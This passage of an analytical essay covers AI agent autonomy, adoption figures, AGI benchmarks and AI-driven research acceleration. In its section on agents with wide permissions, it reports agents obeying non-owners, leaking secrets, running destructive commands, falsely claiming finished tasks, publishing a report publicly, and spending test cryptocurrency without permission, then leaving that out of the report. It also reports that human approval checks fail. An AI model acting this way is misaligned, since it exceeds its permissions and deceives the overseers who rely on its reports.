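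Zheng and colleagues call the data repairs reversible but also warn that a bad job could damage data quality "silently". A company can only reverse damage it has found, so the first system may be riskier than labelled. The two cases illustrate the procedure well, but they can't show that it picks the right level without a comparison to the same systems under looser rules.

An agent may also be allowed to take some actions freely but need permission for others. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a tool for scientific computing whose agent can edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before submitting any computing job or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions. The developers defined an "autopilot" level that requires no confirmation, but they haven't assigned any type of action to it.

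Other developers are far less cautious. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents on the market, places agents that browse the web at the top two of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. Users of two of the five browser agents can't easily step in while the agent carries out a request. Six products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, let companies build agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes and run without human involvement.

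### How often people let agents act alone

The best public data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

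Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. But 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so more frequent interruptions don't always mean closer supervision.

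Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see any later checks by customers. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their work.

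Human involvement doesn't guarantee a useful check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

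With d at 13.6% instead of 90%, reviewing a loan refusal would still cost £20 but prevent only £8.16 of losses, so it would no longer be worth paying for. The agent would be no safer to leave alone, so the bank would need a different kind of check or would have to keep the decision with its staff. A loan officer with half an hour would probably do much better than these testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake. Anthropic also published the experiment to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result.

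*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to act without asking for approval. The alternative was often hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31 reports, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, approving a set-up script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know whether an action matched their instructions, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. This suggests that giving users that information would help.

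If reviewers approve every proposal, the agent has more authority than the company's policy allows. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests inserting some wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking them before they can do harm. A bank could use this test to estimate d for its own loan officers.

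### Adoption in 2026, and Gartner's forecasts

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of American workplaces now use AI, according to the latest Census Bureau figure, and that 28.2% expect to use it within six months. The current share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months ago. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI is above 60%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the overall share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, so adoption has grown noticeably this year.

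However, using AI does not necessarily mean giving it authority. In a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 66% of the firms that used AI relied on it only to help people with their tasks, and 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. The survey covered November 2025 to January 2026, before the strongest current agents existed.

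Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. In May, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that eight in ten respondents considered themselves more productive with AI.

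Between May and June, McKinsey also asked 1,719 people in 97 countries specifically about agents. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% said their organisations were scaling up agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. This order fits the arithmetic reasonably well, because a bad summary of a document usually costs less to fix than a ruined batch of steel.

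Gartner, a consultancy that sells technology advice to companies, made much bolder forecasts. In June 2025 it predicted that 33% of enterprise applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028 (Gartner, 2025). In August it predicted that 40% would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% (Gartner, 2025). Unless the two terms mean quite different things, the August forecast gave a higher figure for a date more than a year earlier.

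In its June announcement, Gartner also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. Nobody counts day-to-day work decisions, so this will be very hard to test. The 0% can be right only under a narrow definition of an agent, because banks' software was already declining suspicious card payments in 2024. Gartner also expected companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or poor control of risks. These predictions can all come true if companies try many agents and keep the ones that work. But Gartner's announcements don't include the calculations behind the predictions, so they are better evidence of what a well-known consultancy told its customers than of what will happen.

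In mid-2025, Gartner (2025) asked 360 people in charge of IT applications about their plans for AI agents. Three-quarters were testing or deploying some kind of agent, or had already done so, but only 15% were even considering fully autonomous ones. Just 13% strongly agreed that they had the right arrangements for managing agents. Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026) predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will give their autonomous agents less independence or withdraw them, after incidents reveal gaps in supervision. Gartner (2026) also predicts that at least 80% of governments will use agents to make routine decisions by 2028, but says that decisions affecting people's rights need systems whose reasoning officials can explain.

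### When agents had wide permissions

Researchers have deliberately given agents far more authority than most companies would. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line. They could also rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail.

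The study describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One agent was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. Agents also resisted some attacks, and one refused to help forge an email.

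A study like this can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the participants were looking for failures. The agents also used their independence less than the researchers expected. They rarely set their own steps towards a goal and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may have been part of the cause.

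AI companies have had similar trouble with their own agents. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By September 26, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*).

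Anthropic described three actions that its automated check had stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

False or incomplete reports are particularly damaging because people often review an agent's work by reading the agent's own account of it. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. Even a careful reviewer could not have discovered the spending from that report alone. Organisations that delegate work to agents therefore need records that the agents can't edit, such as a wallet's list of payments.

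### Whether adoption will take decades

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, even if the technology improves quickly. They distinguish between inventing methods, building useful products and adopting those products, which can only happen as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. Factories, for example, gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

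The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the opposite view in December 2025, arguing that agents are held back by a lack of ability that people mistake for slow adoption. A capable agent would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. Hiring a person is also risky because an employer can't be sure how good they are, whereas copies of a proven agent would all be equally good. On this view, capable agents would spread with little push, and companies that refused them would lose business to companies that didn't.

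Anthropic's data gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that agents were limited by users' trust and the product's design as well as by the models' ability. Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they are given a "deployment overhang". But Patel's explanation fits much of the other evidence. If agents still make mistakes in most long office tasks, companies have a good reason to limit their authority, and the modest adoption figures are weak evidence of how companies would treat an agent that didn't make those mistakes.

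Patel is probably right about work like programming, where users have been switching approvals off by choice and can usually undo the damage. The argument is much weaker for decisions where mistakes are expensive, because even an excellent agent needs time to prove itself. If an agent makes no mistakes in n decisions, the bank can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. The bank needs an error rate below 0.7%, so it would have to check about 400 loan refusals without finding a mistake, which might take a few weeks. If each mistake cost £3 million and everything else stayed the same, it would need about 400,000 decisions without a mistake. Some of these could be tests on past cases, but only where somebody knows the right answer. AI companies also release new models every few months, so much of the record would belong to an agent the bank no longer used.

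## Which milestones were expected before AGI, and what happened when they were reached

It is much harder to judge whether AI has become general than whether an agent does one task well, so researchers have long named milestones in advance, such as beating the world chess champion or proving a famous theorem. AI has now reached many of these, but people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

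### Necessary and sufficient milestones

A milestone is necessary for AGI if every AGI could reach it, so an AI that can't reach it isn't AGI. A milestone is sufficient if only an AGI could reach it, so any AI that reaches it is AGI. Counting the mugs in a photograph is necessary under most definitions, because nearly every adult can do it, but it is far from sufficient.

Forecasters often treat success at a hard task as sufficient for AGI because it would be good evidence of general ability in a person. Fourati (2025) points out in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that people who do well in one broad mental ability tend to do well in others. Someone who can prove a famous theorem can almost certainly count mugs. An AI system, however, can have one ability without the others. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second, but it could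 only play chess.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being AGI, and that an AGI would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If a system that isn't AGI would pass only 2% of the time, a pass raises the forecaster's estimate to 92%. If it would pass half the time, a pass raises the estimate to only 32%. A failure lowers the estimate to about 1% or 2% in either case. The value of a milestone as a sign of AGI therefore depends mostly on how often lesser systems can reach it, which nobody knows until someone builds a lesser system that does.

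Some milestones are neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. Legg's minimal AGI, for example, has to do only what most people typically do, so it wouldn't need to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Tests of reasoning and knowledge

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games in its test *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) use no language or outside knowledge, and the player has to guess both the goal and the rules. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the human standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it.

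ARC Prize had expected AI to go on needing more actions than people even after it could win the games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% on the benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. For each game, it created a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves came next.

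This is strong evidence that a leading model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. But the foundation doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It also believes an AGI should be able to solve the games with its standard scaffold. Astra scored only 62.7% with that scaffold, so by the foundation's standard it hasn't yet reached this necessary milestone.

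FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, was supposed to require the reasoning of a research mathematician. Its hardest group, Tier 4, has about 50 unpublished problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath as a whole, even with unlimited attempts. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once in ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra in September, and LLM Reference records that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in Epoch AI's own run later that month.

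Some of this rise came from corrections to the test. In June, Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed twelve (Digital Applied, 2026). All scores rose, which suggests that correct answers had been marked wrong in the old version.

A perfect score on FrontierMath does not show that an AI can solve harder open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AIs on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems as the hardest and most interesting, and a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Each AI had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

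Even this test may not stay difficult for long. By October 29, less than three months after the conjectures were chosen, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra's 3% therefore partly reflected the limits of the budget and the model, and was a poor guide to what AI could do a few weeks later.

Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, and the organisers rejected any that a leading AI could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). The best model scored about 8% in early 2025, but initial scores were bound to be low because of this selection. In OpenAI's September comparison, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, both with tools. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November.

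These scores show that models have far broader academic knowledge than any one person, but not that they can decide which question to ask or use an answer at work, because each question is already written and has a definite answer. Stanford computer scientist Amelia Hardy told Science News that AGI evaluations are imperfect in much the same way as IQ tests (*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*). That is a good reason not to treat any one evaluation as sufficient evidence of AGI.

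### Proofs of famous open problems

An unsolved problem has no answer key for a model to memorise, so solving one is better evidence of originality than an exam score. But problems can also go unsolved because few people have tried them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and couldn't prove despite several attempts. AI solved it in 2026. *FrontierMath* reports that Epoch AI later removed the problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough.

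In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, now a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. Quanta Magazine noted that both this work and a related result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster relied heavily on earlier ideas from the mathematician Diego Córdoba. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems at once.

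The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous problem left. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood cases, the hypothesis says, every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of exactly 1/2. This limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. In August, Anthropic described an attempt in which Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis but improved a related result along the way.

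On November 20, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day. In ordinary prose, Claude's explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

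*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the result most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. A week earlier, forecasters hadn't expected one until 2035. Yudkowsky argues that the methods used should make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested. That seems right, but it is a much narrower claim than saying that AI is general, because some decisions, such as whether a shop should recall a kettle, can't be checked the way the proof assistant Lean can check a proof of any length.

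The proof doesn't show that AGI has arrived, because a system could do everything Claude did and still be unable to learn a job or read a crowded photograph. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, reaches the same conclusion for a weaker reason. He argues that Alpöge guided Claude for months and that an AGI wouldn't have needed him (Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*). But a typical adult would also have needed a mathematician's guidance, so needing it doesn't rule out AGI at the level of an ordinary person.

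Alpöge's part in the work matters for a different question, whether AI can do research by itself. Epoch used to credit a solution to AI only if AI had worked entirely alone. In September it added a "human + AI" category, because people were actively directing AI to results that they probably couldn't have reached without it. In one such case, a mathematician doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Axios (*AI is changing math*, 2026) that Claude's earlier work already showed it could do interesting research, beyond solving problems people give it. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician, told Fortune that understanding is fundamentally knowing what to ask. By that standard, the easy part is picking a famous conjecture from a list, which mathematicians had already done.

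In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably their most difficult mental work. He may well be right about mathematics, but general ability also includes things that people find easy.

### A score for ten abilities

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Marcus, tried to measure general ability directly. *A Definition of AGI* starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities. Psychologists built the theory from a century of results on human mental tests. The paper adapts ten of these abilities for AI and makes each worth 10% of a total score, where 100% means AGI.

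The tasks are often simple. One checks whether the AI knows that baking bread takes longer than making a sandwich, and another has it draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. The paper describes the tasks but doesn't set fixed questions, so anyone can test a new model on fresh examples. That makes it harder for companies to train for the test, but two graders can give the same model different scores.

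| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The project's website gives scores for only these two models, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old. Current models would almost certainly score higher, particularly on reasoning, where the paper counts the earlier ARC tests as relevant. But the rise from 27 to 57 is a poor basis for predicting when the total will reach 100, because the remaining points are in the abilities where progress has been slowest.

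Equal weights are the most obvious weakness, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that an AI could score 90% overall with no ability to store new memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. Fourati's criticism is that any ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. He proposes a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

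Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and at p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores multiplied together. Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1, which reduces GPT-5's score from 58% (his figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

This is a useful correction, but the 24% isn't very solid. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. Making that number a thousand times larger would double GPT-5's geometric mean without any change in the model. The method still shows why the weakest ability matters. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

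*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the score also leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from the human theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the score's breadth, because psychologists chose the structure before there was any AI they might want to make look good, but finds it unclear whether an AI may rely on prompting to show an ability. A deeper problem is that the theory describes how abilities vary among people, and an AI might do a person's job with a very different set of abilities. A low score on one of the ten abilities is therefore a reason to look for failures at work, but doesn't prove that there will be any.

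### Learning on the job and lasting memory

A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally stop adjusting them before release. If an agent spends a morning learning how the kettle shop keeps its accounts, its weights don't change, and everything it has learned is in its context window or in notes that the scaffold keeps.

Retraining the model after every shift is risky, because the same weights serve many skills and training on one skill can damage another. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a separate module that could keep changing with experience, such as a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra numbers that modifies the model's weights.

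Memory and learning are related but different problems. An agent can read in yesterday's notes that the supplier always blames the courier. Notes are much less effective for passing on a skill, just as a clerk who has read a page about false refund claims is worse at spotting them than one who has handled 5,000.

Models are now very good at recalling information within their context window. On a test of finding the right item among similar ones in texts of up to a million tokens, OpenAI reports 96.3% for Astra and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory across context windows is weaker. In ARC-AGI-3, the standard scaffold let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. With a scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning, Astra scored 99.9%, which was 37 points higher, and much of that difference is probably due to memory. Neither result covers the weeks or months of work that learning a job takes.

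Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, and regard long context windows and searchable files as workarounds that hide the problem. Patel argued in 2025 that people are valuable at work largely because they keep improving, whereas models don't. The case for better learning is strong, but calling notes a workaround seems too strict. People also rely on notebooks, and an employer cares whether an agent improves over time, wherever the improvement is stored.

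### Consistency

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, because it usually picks each token partly at random. Small changes in a question's wording or layout can also cause errors. Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try, which hides this inconsistency.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the strictest score estimates how often it would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. A model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 in a family has a single-try score of 96% but a strict score of only 33%, because four answers drawn from the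 six on the variant with the mistake will all be correct only a third of the time.

| Model | Single try | Right every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random, it would get all 16 right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It scored 92.4% because it tends to fail the same question repeatedly. But failing one question is a weak predictor of whether a model will fail the other three in the family, so most of these mistakes don't seem to come from a missing skill.

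The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models are more reliable on ordinary easy questions than they were here. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had dropped any that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody tested whether a person could get 16 in a row right, so the results show that models are inconsistent but not that they are less consistent than people.

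Legg's proposed test has teams spend months looking for weak points, so a system must be consistent to qualify as AGI. Consistency matters less under definitions based on the average quality of work, although an employer would still want to know which one of 50 routine answers is wrong.

### Visual perception

About 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam came from misreading an image. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects, often when one object partly hid another. Another model classified the mistakes, but a second model's classification gave nearly the same share of image misreadings. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive reasoning about pictures, similarly found that 53% of failures involved perception and only 5% involved abstract reasoning.

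A model typically turns an image into numerical summaries of small patches before reasoning about it. If the summaries don't record that a ring holds nine keys rather than eight, longer reasoning won't recover the missing information. Kelly and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision.

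The researchers also compared which kinds of question were hard for people and for models, and found a negative correlation (−0.64, where −1 is a perfect reversal). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models. This resembles Moravec's paradox, the old observation that tasks people find effortless are often hard for computers. The result is also the clearest evidence against judging AI's general ability by tasks that people find difficult.

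*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. Even with three tries per question, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6%, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. The researchers had removed questions that models found too easy, so the scores reflect the models' remaining weaknesses rather than their everyday visual ability.

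Those weaknesses are shrinking quickly. The strict score on vision in Humanity's First Exam rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Hendrycks and colleagues count vision among their ten necessary abilities, and any agent that works through a screen needs it, but vision is also the gap here with the strongest evidence of closing.

### Physical work

Robots lag much further behind. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets out a ladder of robot autonomy based on what the robot does and what a person still has to do:

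| Level | The robot | The person |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | copies a person's movements | controls every movement |
| L1 | performs single skills, such as gripping | breaks the job into steps and orders each one |
| L2 | completes one fixed task in a controlled setting | watches, ready to take over |
| L3 | follows spoken or written instructions through several steps | helps when the robot asks |
| L4 | carries out long jobs alone within a limited field | sets the mission and deals with exceptions remotely |
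| L5 | works anywhere, with common sense and lifelong learning | states goals and preferences |

The best general robot models have reached L3. The survey found no evidence of sustained, unattended work at L4 across a broad field. Driverless taxis carry passengers, but they perform only one kind of task, on roads that companies have carefully mapped.

Small errors are part of the difficulty because they accumulate. A robot that learns by imitating people sees mostly successful movements. If it grips a cup slightly too high, it may end up in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Software agents make mistakes too, but they can often reread a file or undo a change, while a robot can't undo dropping a cup. The survey predicts that L4 robots will need the same loop of acting and checking that software agents use.

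Whether AGI needs physical skills depends almost entirely on the definition, and an AI could meet most definitions without them. Morris and colleagues' grid covers only non-physical tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they are measuring minds rather than bodies. They reserve physical work for "Replacement AI", which would do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. OpenAI's charter is less clear, because "most economically valuable work" could include much building, cooking and nursing.

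### Tests still ahead

After Astra's result, the ARC Prize Foundation began exploring tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of originality. Developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

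The date is well chosen because the AI would have most of the ideas and evidence behind general relativity, but no text in which anyone had put them together. By 1911 Einstein had already proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry he would need. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, so anyone could check a new theory against that number.

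The test would be hard to run fairly. A single later document in the training data could reveal the answer, and there is far less text from before 1911 than current models learn from, so a failure might show only that the AI had too little training data. Success would be very strong evidence that the AI can form new theories, which Legg's "full AGI" must be able to do, but it would not show that the AI could learn a job or see reliably. An AI could also be an AGI without passing, since almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have done so.

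The wording of the request would also matter. Asking an AI for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity would already give it much of Einstein's insight, because few physicists of the time thought that was the problem to work on. A harder version of the test would give the AI the physics of 1911 and let it choose its own question.

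## How AI research done by AI could shorten the path

Agents can also help build better agents. If they speed up that work, the next generation arrives sooner and, being more capable, can speed up the work further. This feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason some forecasters expect AGI much earlier than a steady trend would suggest.

At present, people run the cycle of AI research. A researcher at an AI company has an idea for a cheaper way to train a model, writes code to test it, runs the experiment on a cluster of chips, studies the result and decides what to try next. An agent might cut the programming from a week to an hour, but that wouldn't shorten an experiment that needs three days on the chips.

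Whether the loop would keep accelerating depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and making the software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, so if the first takes six months, the second takes under five and the third under four. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software-only singularity because it doesn't need new chips.

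### Automated coders, researchers and experts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses three milestones to track the loop. The first, the Automated Coder (AC), is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People still choose the experiments at this stage. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the second, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The third, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI.

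*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that has a superhuman AI coder by March 2027 and runs 200,000 copies of it. In the scenario, algorithmic progress becomes only about four times as fast, because the company is short of computing power for experiments and coding is only part of research. By September the company has an AI that is also better than people at the research itself, and algorithmic progress is about 50 times as fast.

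The AI Futures Model expresses this kind of scenario in equations. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run. Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them well, determines how much the company learns from each one. The company uses what it learns to make its software more efficient, with diminishing returns, and better software combined with more training compute produces a more capable AI. That AI then contributes more coding labour and better taste. In this model, an AC mainly increases the number of experiments, while an SAR also increases the value of each one.

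### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how fast the loop is already running comes from METR, which Anthropic invited to review its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment in detail. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

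METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

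Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including Anthropic's newer internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that these models also rule out a reading that the public models alone could support, in which the pace jumped once when Mythos appeared and was otherwise unchanged. A single jump would be weak evidence of a loop, since it might come from one unusually good idea or one unusually large training run.

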